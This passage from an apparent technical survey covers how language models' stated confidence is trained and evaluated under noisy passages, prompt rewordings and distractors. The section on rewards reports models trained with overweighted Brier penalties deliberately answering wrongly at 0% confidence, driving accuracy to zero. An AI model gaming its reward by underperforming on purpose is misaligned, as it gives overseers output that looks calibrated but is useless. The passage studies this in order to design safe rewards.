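The first experiment measured how each type of added passage affects an untrained model's stated confidence. With only a gold passage, Llama-3.1-8B had an average ECE of 0.093 over four question-answering datasets. Adding two relevant passages raised it to about 0.14, and adding two irrelevant ones raised it to about 0.16. In tests on two of the datasets, both kinds of passage made the model more confident, although they contained no new evidence.

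Adding two counterfactual passages to the gold passage raised ECE to between 0.445 and 0.525, depending on where the gold passage appeared. The model's average confidence stayed close to its level with the gold passage alone, but many more of its answers were wrong. When the gold passage came first, AUROC fell from 0.684 to 0.431, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones.

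### NOVA's three rules

Liu and colleagues propose three rules for how a model should respond. Let $f_\theta(q,\mathcal{P})$ be the model's answer and stated confidence for question $q$ with passages $\mathcal{P}$, and let $f_\theta(q,\varnothing)$ be its answer and stated confidence without passages.

Conflict independence applies when the passages include a counterfactual one. Because the model can't tell which passage is right, it should rely on what it learned in training:

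$$f_\theta(q,\mathcal{P})\approx f_\theta(q,\varnothing).$$

Noise invariance requires irrelevant passages $\mathcal{P}_{\text{irr}}$ to make no difference:

$$f_\theta(q,\mathcal{P})\approx f_\theta(q,\mathcal{P}\setminus\mathcal{P}_{\text{irr}}).$$

Parametric fallback applies when there is no gold passage. The model should again answer as if it had received no passages. ("Parametric" refers to knowledge stored in the model's parameters.)

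A model can't apply these rules directly because its input doesn't show which passages are gold and which are counterfactual. The prompt therefore has the model label a passage "highly relevant" if the passage suggests any answer, right or wrong. If the highly relevant passages agree, or if there is only one, the model should rely on them. If they contradict each other, or if there are none, it should use its own knowledge.

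In this practical version, the first rule doesn't guard against a counterfactual passage that appears alone. That passage is then the only highly relevant one, so the prompt tells the model to believe it. The training data doesn't cover this case, because every training group with a counterfactual passage also contains the gold one. When Liu and colleagues gave the untrained Llama-3.1-8B only counterfactual passages, its average ECE was 0.777.

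A model that relies on its own knowledge can also reject a passage that is right. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the question asks which planet a cartoon alien comes from. The gold passage says Rigel VII, and two counterfactual passages name other planets. The untrained model chose one of the wrong planets with 80% confidence. After training, the model noted the contradiction, ignored all three passages and answered "Xenon Prime", which none of them mentions, with 10% confidence. Its confidence was much more appropriate, but it had discarded the correct answer. Liu and colleagues accept this trade-off because they aim to make confidence reliable when the evidence conflicts, not to work out which passage is right.

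The rules also can't fix calibration by themselves, because under two of them the model falls back on the confidence it has without passages. Without passages, the four models tested had average ECEs of 0.538 to 0.682. A model that followed the rules perfectly but kept that confidence would still be badly calibrated whenever it used its own knowledge, so the training data has to correct the confidence as well.

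### From 96,000 responses to 1,945 examples

Liu and colleagues started with HotpotQA questions, whose answers require facts from more than one source. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write relevant, irrelevant and counterfactual passages, then built three kinds of passage group. Conflicting groups contain the gold passage and at least one counterfactual passage. Consistent groups contain the gold passage with relevant or irrelevant ones. Unhelpful groups contain only relevant and irrelevant passages.

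Each model then wrote 16 responses to every prompt. In each response, the model had to judge each passage, judge whether the passages together pointed to one answer, apply the rules, and finish with an answer and its confidence in that answer. This is a form of best-of-N sampling, which means generating several responses and keeping the best. The table shows how many of Llama-3.1-8B's responses remained after each filter.

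| Filter | Responses left |
|---|---|
| None | 96,000 |
| The program can read the answer, confidence and judgements | 78,200 |
| The judgements of the passages are correct | 35,255 |
| The response mentions the rules | 28,790 |
| Only the response with the lowest Brier score for each prompt | 4,895 |
| Only questions that remain for all four models | 2,801 |
| Fewer consistent groups, to balance the data | 1,945 |

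The judgement filter removed more than half of the readable responses. The rule filter was weaker. It checked for keywords such as "rules" and "Step 4" (the step where the model is supposed to apply the rules), so a response could pass even if it applied the wrong rule.

Finally, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own surviving responses for two passes through the data. No stronger model supplied the reasoning or the confidence, although Gemini wrote the noisy passages.

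### Results with three passages

The tests used three passages per question, as in training. They covered HotpotQA and three datasets absent from training: StrategyQA, Natural Questions and Bamboogle. The table gives averages over all four. "Labels only" means fine-tuning on the same answers and confidences without the reasoning that led to them.

| Model | ECE, plain prompt | ECE, prompt with rules | ECE, labels only | ECE, NOVA | AUROC, prompt with rules | AUROC, NOVA |
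|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.353 | 0.266 | 0.667 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.315 | 0.264 | 0.697 | 0.768 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.440 | 0.311 | 0.615 | 0.679 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.517 | 0.344 | 0.571 | 0.723 |

NOVA had the lowest average ECE for every model, 9 to 15 points below the plain prompt. Accuracy rose by one to two points for three of the models but fell by about five for Llama-3.1-8B.

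Much of the improvement in ECE came from the rules in the prompt. A trained model receives the same rules, so the effect of training is the difference between the "prompt with rules" and "NOVA" columns, which is only 4 to 6 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rules accounted for two-thirds of the total reduction in ECE. Training did more for AUROC, raising it by 6 to 15 points over the prompt with rules. For three of the four models, the rules alone had lowered AUROC compared with the plain prompt.

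All four models still have an ECE above 0.25, which Liu and colleagues, following an earlier paper, treat as unsatisfactory. The averages also make NOVA look a little better, because it did best on Bamboogle with every model, and Bamboogle counts as much as each of the other datasets despite having only 150 questions to their 800. Without Bamboogle, the average ECE rises from 0.264 to 0.315 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.344 to 0.369 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

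Training on labels alone lowered ECE for the two ordinary models but raised it for the two distilled ones, from 0.437 to 0.517 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Liu and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from learning to reason about noise, not from copying confidence labels. The comparison only partly supports this. The distilled models had learned from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, to write out long reasoning, and training them on bare answers may have taught them to skip it. Skipping it could have worsened their calibration, whatever the reasoning was about. A better control would use reasoning of similar length without the judgements and the rules.

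Liu and colleagues also tried to measure the contribution of each rule. They started with the plain-prompt responses and substituted the NOVA model's responses for one kind of question at a time, such as questions with no highly relevant passage. ECE fell for all three kinds of question in both models they tested this way. This shows that NOVA helps in each situation, but the substituted responses came from a model trained on all three rules, so testing whether each rule is necessary would require training a separate model without it.

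### Choosing responses after the outcome is known

NOVA's most questionable step is choosing the response with the lowest Brier score. The Brier score rewards honest confidence only while the outcome is unknown, but NOVA's filter compares responses after checking their answers. By then, the best score goes to 0% confidence in a wrong answer or 100% confidence in a right one. The filter therefore ranks a response with an honest 20% confidence below a wrong answer with 5% confidence and a right answer with 95%.

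The filter also prefers lucky right answers. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01, while a wrong one scores 0.64 at 80% and 0.04 at 20%. Since overconfident models seldom give wrong answers a very low confidence, a right answer will usually win if there is one. If each response has a chance $q$ of being right and $n$ responses reach this filter, the chance of having at least one right answer is

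$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

On average, about six of Llama-3.1-8B's responses per prompt reached the filter. If the model gets a question right only 20% of the time, at least one of six independent responses will be right 74% of the time. If the filter keeps right answers with 90% confidence when there are any, and otherwise keeps wrong answers with 10% confidence, the average confidence in the training data is 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 ≈ 0.69, even though a new response to the same question would be right only 20% of the time.

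The effect of the filter depends on whether the model can recognize the lucky answers. If the reasoning behind right and wrong answers is distinguishable, the model learns from the filtered data to be confident in right answers and doubtful of wrong ones. This would explain the higher AUROC. If the reasoning looks alike, the model can only learn the average confidence in the filtered data, which makes it overconfident on difficult questions.

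The other filters could add to this bias. They keep only prompts for which the model judged every passage correctly at least once, and only questions that remained for all four models. These questions are probably easier than those in the test, so the confidence that suits them may be too high for harder questions.

The published results don't show how large the bias is. NOVA lowered ECE despite it, so any harm must be smaller than the benefit of the rest of the method. But the remaining error is large even on HotpotQA, the dataset used for training, where ECEs range from 0.28 to 0.39. Liu and colleagues write that the trained models' confidence on HotpotQA closely follows their accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with errors that large.

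The 16 responses can provide a less biased target. If three of the 16 are right, a developer could pick one of the well-reasoned responses at random and set its confidence to 3/16, or about 19%. That number gives the lowest average Brier score over all 16 outcomes, so it restores the incentive for honest reporting that the filter removes. But right and wrong answers to the same question would get the same confidence, which might reduce the gain in AUROC. Training one model on each target and comparing their ECE and AUROC would show whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

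## Stable confidence across prompt wordings and formats

Most of the perturbations discussed so far alter the material a model has to judge, such as a question, an image or a set of passages. The instructions around that material also vary. For example, one developer may ask for confidence as a percentage while another asks for a label. Kim and Kang found that such changes can greatly alter token-probability confidence even when the answer stays the same. Some researchers train models to give the same answer under every wording, while others train them to report calibrated confidence, usually under a single wording.

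### Five prompts for every question

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks. They asked each question in five ways: a paraphrase, reordered instructions, a prompt with three worked examples, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and an implicit framing of the task.

Accuracy often depended heavily on the prompt. On the film reviews in SST-2, Mistral-7B's accuracy differed by 50 points between its best and worst prompts, excluding the one that asked for reasoning. If the model's average confidence were the same under both prompts, it would differ from accuracy by at least 25 points under one of them. The smaller Phi-4-mini's accuracy differed by only 8 points. Across ten models, the correlation between model size and this accuracy gap ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 depending on the benchmark,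 and was never statistically significant.

However, some of the spread in accuracy probably comes from the scoring. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had a spread of 92 points on SST-2, so its accuracy under one prompt was below 9%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the scorer may have failed to read the model's answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee show this problem on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Average accuracy fell from 80% to 14% when the prompt asked for reasoning, because the scorer read only the first character and the responses began with words like "Let" or "The". When the models added a final answer letter to the same responses, accuracy was 81%. The scorer alone would have made a model with a steady confidence of 80% look 66 points overconfident.

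Confidence computed from token probabilities has a similar problem, because it depends on which tokens are counted. Suppose a model gives "A" a 5% probability of being its first token, the other answer letters 1% combined, and words that start a sentence the remaining 94%. Its confidence in A is 5% as a raw probability but 83% as a share of the probability on answer letters. Switching between these two definitions changed ECE by 0.149 on average, and in the most extreme case from 0.891 to 0.066.

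Stated confidence was far too high on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each. The five models examined most closely got 16% to 29% of the questions right, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal changed this excess by less than 10 points for four of the five models. Some replies also contained no readable confidence. With the paraphrased prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for fewer than 1% of the questions in two datasets, although it usually gave one under the other prompts. An ECE calculated only from readable replies would not reflect these missing values.

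### A number, a label or a pass

An average can stay the same while the confidence in individual answers changes. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested for this with five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions and mathematics problems. They asked for confidence in three formats:

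- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

If the formats measured the same thing, they should rank the questions in a similar order. Ghosh and colleagues decided in advance that a rank correlation of at least 0.60 would count as agreement (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). The correlation was 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and the choice to answer, and −0.069 between numbers and the choice to answer.

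These correlations may exaggerate the disagreement. About 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to compare, and the third format has only two possible values. But a lack of variation can't explain why the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of at least 90%. An answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average, so answering is better than passing whenever $p$ is above two-thirds.

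Both studies used small models, so the largest systems may be more consistent.

### Training for the same answer

Prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL), from 2024, trains a model on a clean request $x$ and a version $\tilde{x}$ with paraphrases, synonyms or similar-sounding phrases. As Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, PPCL uses the correct answer $y$ for both versions and adds a JS divergence between the two outputs:

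$$L = -\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})+\lambda\,\text{JS}\bigl(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(\tilde{x})\bigr).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the last term. PPCL recovered much of the performance that models lost when the wording changed.

Latent adversarial paraphrasing, an adversarial training method from 2025, searches for a change to the model's internal representation that acts like a difficult paraphrase, within limits meant to preserve the meaning, and trains the model on the result. This raised the worst-case win rate, the share of comparisons won under the least favourable wording, by about 0.5% to 4%. The results Hejabi and colleagues cite for both methods measure answer quality, not confidence.

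Their own method, Flip-Flop Consistency, doesn't need correct answers. It puts each question into $V$ templates and takes the answer that more than half of them produce, $a^*$, as the label. The main part of the loss is then

$$L_{\text{consensus}} = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\ln p_\theta\bigl(a^*\mid x^{(v)}\bigr).$$

A second part moves the outputs under the other templates towards the average output of the templates that chose $a^*$ most confidently. Questions without a majority answer contribute nothing.

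Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of 11 classification datasets, using 4 to 15 prompt templates per dataset. On average, the probability that two random templates gave the same answer rose from 67% to 78%, and the F1 score, a measure of answer quality, rose from 47.5 to 56.5. Training with the consensus part of the method alone gave the same gain in agreement and an F1 score only 0.6 points lower. Agreement also rose on templates left out of training.

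Hejabi and colleagues did not evaluate calibration, and there is reason to expect their method to harm it. If ten of 15 templates produce "yes" and five produce "no", the split is evidence that the model is unsure, but the consensus loss trains all 15 towards 100% "yes". If majorities of this size are right 65% of the time, a model that fully matched this target would be 35 points overconfident on such questions. Swarm distillation, an older method that moves every output towards the average over templates, would preserve some of the uncertainty. If each template gave its own answer 90% probability, the average probability of "yes" would be 63%. However, swarm distillation slightly lowered agreement in Hejabi and colleagues' experiments.

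Agreement can also rise without any improvement in the answers. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Flip-Flop Consistency raised Llama-3.2-3B's agreement from 59% to 65% while its F1 score fell from 35 to 30.

### Training a model to grade answers

Work on confidence usually starts with data on which answers were right. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) collected about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, along with a model's answers and whether each was correct. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, to answer a fixed query about whether the proposed answer is right, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The confidence is the probability of "ii". It is therefore a token probability, but it estimates the chance that the answer is correct rather than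 the chance of its exact wording.

The loss is cross-entropy on the reply, plus a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions. Adding the penalty lowered average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%.

Kapoor and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions and tested them on open-ended ones, and the reverse. Confidence estimates were almost as good as when the training and test formats matched, although moving from multiple-choice to open-ended questions was harder. A simpler method, which trained a small classifier on the unchanged model's internal features, did not transfer well in that direction.

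One control experiment suggests why this confidence might also be stable under paraphrase. Kapoor and colleagues replaced the training answers with wrong ones but kept the original correctness labels, so the adapter could learn only which questions the model tends to get wrong. The adapter still did about as well as the small classifier, though much worse than the full method. A judgement based partly on a question's subject should change little when the question is reworded. However, Kapoor and colleagues kept the query fixed, so they avoided the problem Ghosh and colleagues found but did not solve it.

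### A reward for honest confidence

The methods for stated confidence rely on proper scores. In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If only correct answers earn a reward, a model gains nothing by admitting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore subtract a Brier score. For an answer with outcome $o$ and stated confidence $c$, their method, RLCR, gives the reward

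$$R = o-(c-o)^2.$$

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is highest when $c = p$, where it equals

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

A model with a 60% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. With honest confidence, the average reward is $p^2$, where $p$ is the chance of being right, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This reward applies to every response, so lucky guesses don't replace the failures in the training data, as they can with NOVA's filter, which picks one response after checking the outcomes.

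Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, some without the passages needed to answer them. With a reward for correctness alone, ECE was 0.37 and AUROC 0.50. The error rate was also 37%, so the model must have stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer. RLCR lowered ECE to 0.03 and raised AUROC to 0.69, but accuracy fell by about one point. On six other datasets, RLCR had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the correctness reward and 0.40 for the original model.

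In their closest test of a changed prompt, Damani and colleagues removed the instruction to analyse uncertainty before stating confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other datasets. Calibration therefore survived a substantial change, but the change went beyond rewording, because it also removed the model's chance to reason about its doubts. They also had the model analyse the same answer several times. Its confidence usually varied little, but the prompt stayed the same throughout.

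### When a wrong answer pays

If the Brier penalty is weighted too heavily, a model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose than by trying to answer correctly. With a weight $k$ on the penalty, a model that has a probability $p$ of being correct and reports it honestly earns $p - kp(1-p)$ on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, which is higher when $p$ is below $1-1/k$. At a weight of 2, this is true of any question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right.

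*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens in practice. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training with different rewards. HotpotQA here includes questions with missing passages, and DeepMath is a set of difficult math problems.

| Reward | When giving up pays | HotpotQA, easy (%) | HotpotQA, hard (%) | DeepMath, easy (%) |
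|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | Never | 63.2 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | Below 50% | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | Below 65% | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Brier score only | Below 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last model should be very well calibrated if it reports 0% confidence, but it is useless. The double Brier penalty did almost no harm on another set of math problems, so we can use the theory to identify which rewards are risky, but not to predict when a model will exploit them.

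Tan and colleagues also derive a general condition for safe rewards. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer at confidence $c$ and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Honest confidence is optimal, and giving up never pays, if

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}\le 0\quad\text{and}\quad f(0)\ge g(0).$$

The second part requires a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is zero. RLCR's reward meets this condition because both answers earn 0. The double penalty violates it because the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one earns 0.

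Many rewards meet this condition, and they differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. In the experiments, rewards that penalized overconfidence less generally produced more confident models. Although the condition makes a reward safe in theory, one reward that meets it lowered accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33%. The main experiments varied the reward, the model and the dataset, but not the wording of the prompt.

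### Confidence as a choice among 101 numbers

Reinforcement learning is slow because the model must generate many responses. *ConfTuner* avoids this with a loss that works directly on the token for the stated number. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, take the probabilities $q_0,\dots,q_{100}$ that the model gives to the numbers from 0 to 100 and minimize

$$L=\sum_{i=0}^{100}q_i\left(o-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

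Suppose the model has a 60% chance of writing "90" and a 40% chance of writing "50". The loss is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.106 if its answer is right and 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.586 if it is wrong. On average, the loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. Training took four minutes on 2,000 HotpotQA examples.

Li and colleagues then asked the trained models for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead of a number. The table gives averages over HotpotQA and four other datasets.

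| Model | ECE, numbers: before | after | AUROC, numbers: before | after | AUROC, labels: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.651 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 | 0.552 | 0.629 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 | 0.519 | 0.664 |

Most of the improvement in AUROC remained when Llama expressed its confidence with the labels or in ordinary sentences, which GPT-4o converted into percentages. Li and colleagues call the sentences comparable to the numbers, which is fair for AUROC but overstates their calibration. Average ECE was 0.148 with sentences and 0.108 with numbers, and on HotpotQA it was four times as high with sentences (0.164 against 0.041).

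These results don't show that the formats agree on individual questions. Two formats can separate right from wrong answers equally well overall but make mistakes on different questions.

Transfer was weaker between less similar tasks. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B either to state their confidence in one answer as a number or to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on numbers reduced GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on school mathematics from 0.75 to 0.04. But training on one task did not reliably improve the other, and only training on both produced broader gains. Choosing between questions may require something that rating one answer does not, which would explain why transfer between labels and numbers was stronger.

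### A loss for calibration and stability

Training for consistent answers doesn't address whether confidence is justified, and training for calibrated confidence mostly doesn't address whether it stays stable when the prompt changes. PPCL is a partial exception. Its cross-entropy is a proper score for the probabilities of the answers, so it could in principle make token-probability confidence both calibrated and stable. Steyvers and colleagues come close to this for stated confidence, because they derive the targets for both tasks from how often the model repeats its answer when sampled several times. But none of the objectives described here combines a proper score for stated confidence with a penalty on differences between wordings.

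Such a loss is easy to write down. Take one proposed answer to a question, with outcome $o$, and ask for the model's confidence in it under $V$ paraphrases. If these confidences are $c_1,\dots,c_V$ and their mean is $\bar{c}$, the loss could be

$$L=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}(c_v-o)^2+\frac{\lambda}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}(c_v-\bar{c})^2.$$

The first term is the average Brier score and the second penalizes the spread. Rearranging gives

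$$L=(\bar{c}-o)^2+\frac{1+\lambda}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}(c_v-\bar{c})^2.$$

The Brier score therefore already penalizes spread, even when $\lambda$ is zero. For confidences of 90%, 70% and 50% in a right answer, the average Brier score is 0.117, of which 0.090 comes from the mean being too low and 0.027 from the spread. Training ConfTuner on several paraphrases of each question might achieve much of the aim. The extra penalty would be most useful on questions without known answers, because calculating the spread doesn't require $o$.

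This works because the proposed answer stays fixed. If the model may answer differently under each wording, the penalty can damage calibration. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. With the Brier score alone, the best confidences are 80% and 40%. With $\lambda = 1$, they are 70% and 50%, so the model is 10 points underconfident under the first wording and 10 points overconfident under the second. A developer could avoid this by applying the penalty only to wordings that produce the same answer.

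For stated confidence, $c_v$ could be the average of the possible confidence numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, $\sum_i q_i\,i/100$. Training could then adjust the spread directly, as ConfTuner does with the score. Labels would first need numerical values.

A large $\lambda$ can again favor a constant output, because a model that always states its overall accuracy has no spread. Suppose a model is right on 90% of one half of its questions and 30% of the other. A constant confidence of 60% has a Brier score of 0.24, while stating 90% for the first half and 30% for the second lowers it to 0.15. If the confidence of the better model varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, its total loss is 0.15 + 0.01(1 + $\lambda$), so the constant confidence has the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds 8. A similar effect can already make stated confidence look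 better than it is. After Ghosh and colleagues calibrated it, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147), because it stayed close to the overall accuracy.

Stated confidence can vary between repeated responses to the same prompt, as it did in the analyses that Damani and colleagues repeated. A test of the loss would also need to measure this variation as a baseline, because only the spread beyond it is due to the wording.

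## Should confidence hold or fall when the input changes?

Some of the training methods described so far push confidence in opposite directions. Consistency losses train a model to give the same output when the wording changes, because the right answer hasn't changed. The opposing view is that confidence should fall when a small edit changes the model's answer, because the model probably didn't know the answer. (Under NOVA's rules, the model should be invariant to irrelevant passages and fall back on its own knowledge when no passage helps.) The two views conflict less than they seem to, because stable confidence and calibrated confidence are different properties.

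### Stability and calibration

Suppose a model is right on 80% of clean questions and 70% of misspelt ones, and its average confidence is 80% on both. Its confidence is stable, but it is 10 points too high on the misspelt questions. If its confidence had dropped to 70% on those questions, the model would have been calibrated on both sets, but its confidence would not have been stable.

Let $a$ and $c$ be accuracy and average confidence on clean inputs, and $a'$ and $c'$ the same quantities on perturbed inputs. Then

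$$c'-a' = (c-a)+(c'-c)+(a-a').$$

The first term on the right is zero if the model is calibrated on clean inputs, and the second is zero if its confidence is stable. The remaining term, $a-a'$, is the accuracy lost to the perturbation. Both aims can therefore be met only if training restores that accuracy. If training raised accuracy on the misspelt questions from 70% to 77%, confidence would still need to fall by 3 points.

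This condition concerns averages, so calibration can still fail at particular confidence levels. In Yu and colleagues' French tests, it failed for Qwen3-14B's answers at about 46% confidence.

A consistency loss on the whole output avoids the conflict if it works perfectly, because the answers then stay the same along with the confidence. A penalty on confidence alone can leave the conflict in place, since confidence can stay at 80% while the answers get worse. Pinneri and Louizos argue that models with consistent answers tend to be well calibrated and vice versa, but neither property guarantees the other.

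Xia and colleagues measure robustness by comparing confidence only across prompts that lead to equivalent answers. If a model answers "the Seine" to two wordings of a question, it is either right both times or wrong both times, so there is no reason for its confidence to differ. They also want confidence to change when the meaning of the answer changes. In their simulation, the predictor that always gave 50% had a perfect stability score and a sensitivity score of zero. Most of the ten methods they tested for estimating confidence on 11 language models were robust and stable but did poorly at giving different confidence to answers with different meanings.

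Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, argues that confidence should hold when the prompt changes but the evidence does not. The probability that a patient needs urgent care depends on the patient's record, however the prompt presents it. In his example, a model assigns 45% to "urgent review" and 15% to "immediate escalation" under one prompt, then 20% and 40% under a reworded one, so the total for urgent care stays at 60%. In his experiments, estimates based on such groups of phrases were mostly stable under paraphrase, but the order of the evidence still affected them.

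Dixon's argument is about how strongly the evidence supports an answer, while calibration is about how often a particular model is right. These are the same only if the model uses the evidence equally well under every wording.

### The answers that change

A perturbation can lower accuracy only by changing answers. Suppose the typos in the example change 20 of 100 answers. Twelve go from right to wrong, two from wrong to right, and six from one wrong answer to another.

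| Answers | Number | Right on clean text | Right on misspelt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80 | 68 (85%) | 68 (85%) |
| Changed | 20 | 12 (60%) | 2 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 80 (80%) | 70 (70%) |

Each side is right about one row of the table. Confidence should stay at 85% for the unchanged answers and fall from 60% to 10% for the changed ones. On the misspelt text, a model that gave every answer 70% confidence would be calibrated, but its Brier score would be 0.21, compared with 0.12 for a model that gave 85% to the unchanged answers and 10% to the changed ones (lower is better).

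The figures are invented, but there is evidence that fragile answers are less often right even before the input is edited. Yu and colleagues also found that answers flipped most often when the model's top two options had similar probabilities. The model's confidence therefore already partly indicates which answers are fragile, so testing stability is useful only if it reveals errors that can't be detected from confidence alone.

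A model can't identify which group its answer belongs to from a single question, but a developer can find out by altering the question and asking again. Several methods do this at test time without changing the model's weights.

### Trying to talk a model out of its answer

In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) add misleading claims, or distractors, to the prompt, one in favour of each option the model did not choose. A distractor can be an assertion that Wikipedia gives the other answer, a question about whether the other answer could be right, or a misleading sentence inserted into the text the model has to judge.

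Let $\hat{y}$ be the original answer and $p$ its confidence, and let $\hat{y}_j$ and $p_j$ be the answer and confidence with distractor $j$ out of $k$. CaliDist calculates

$$\mu=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j:\,\hat{y}_j\ne\hat{y}}p_j,\qquad \delta=\Bigl|\,p-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\Bigr|,\qquad r=\frac{1-\mu}{\delta+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\mu$ is high if the model often changes its answer and is confident in the new one, $\delta$ measures how far average confidence moves, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. CaliDist rescales the reliability score $r$ to a value $\tilde{r}$ between 0 and 10, then multiplies the original confidence by

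$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\tilde{r}-\alpha)}}.$$

It chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimize the Brier score on 200 labelled examples.

Suppose a model chooses among three options with 95% confidence. With one distractor, it keeps its answer at 85% confidence. With the other, it switches to a new answer at 80% confidence. Then $\mu$ is 0.40, $\delta$ is 0.125 and $r$ is 4.8. If the answer had stayed the same with both distractors, at 93% and 91% confidence, $r$ would have been about 33. In the first case, if the $r$ of 4.8 rescales to 2, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the multiplier is 0.73 and confidence falls from 95% to 69%.

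Jawad and Caragea report that CaliDist lowered ECE from 23% to 7% on average across six models and seven classification datasets. But much of that improvement may come from lowering confidence on every answer. Qwen3-8B gave nearly 100% confidence to all its answers on MSciNLI, a test of inference between scientific sentences, and got about 61% of them right. Giving every answer 61% confidence would have produced a Brier score of 0.237, only slightly worse than CaliDist's scores of 0.226 to 0.234.

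Temperature scaling should also be able to lower average confidence to 61%, but it left Qwen3's ECE at 35.5% on this dataset, perhaps because the search for a temperature stopped too early. It worked better on Llama-3.1-8B, where average ECE was 7.4% with temperature scaling and 4.1% to 4.5% with CaliDist. The two methods' Brier scores on that model were almost equal, at 0.182 and about 0.180 respectively.

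The AUROC results are better evidence that unstable answers are more likely to be wrong, because AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ranked, and lowering them all in the same proportion doesn't change the ranking. CaliDist raised Qwen3's AUROC by 4 to 10 points on the four datasets for which Jawad and Caragea report it. They also found that accuracy on the unmodified prompts was often above 80–90% when distractors rarely changed the answer, and fell sharply as changes became more common.

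The multiplier is always below 1, so CaliDist can't correct underconfidence. On HellaSWAG, Gemini 2.0 Flash's stated confidence had an ECE of 22.6% with and without CaliDist. The model seems to have answered about 90% of those questions correctly, so it must have been mostly underconfident. For stated confidence, CaliDist barely changed the average ECE across three datasets for either Gemini or GPT-4o-mini. When confidence came from token probabilities, CaliDist lowered GPT-4o-mini's ECE from 20.6% to between 2.8% and 4.1%.

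With one distractor for each rejected option, the method needs two extra model calls for a three-way choice and nine for a ten-way choice. The prompts are also longer. On MSciNLI, the version that cites a false authority needed about four times as much input text as asking the question once.

These results don't show how confidence should respond to typos or paraphrases, because the distractors support a wrong answer. A model may also accept a claim about Wikipedia because it was trained to rely on sources, even if it could have answered correctly without the claim.

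### Asking the question in other ways

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, look for instability with paraphrases, which are closer to the perturbations that users produce. Instead of asking one version of a question six times, they ask six versions once each. They represent the answers as points, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together, and treat a wide spread as a sign of doubt. If each paraphrase gets several answers, the total spread splits into two parts:

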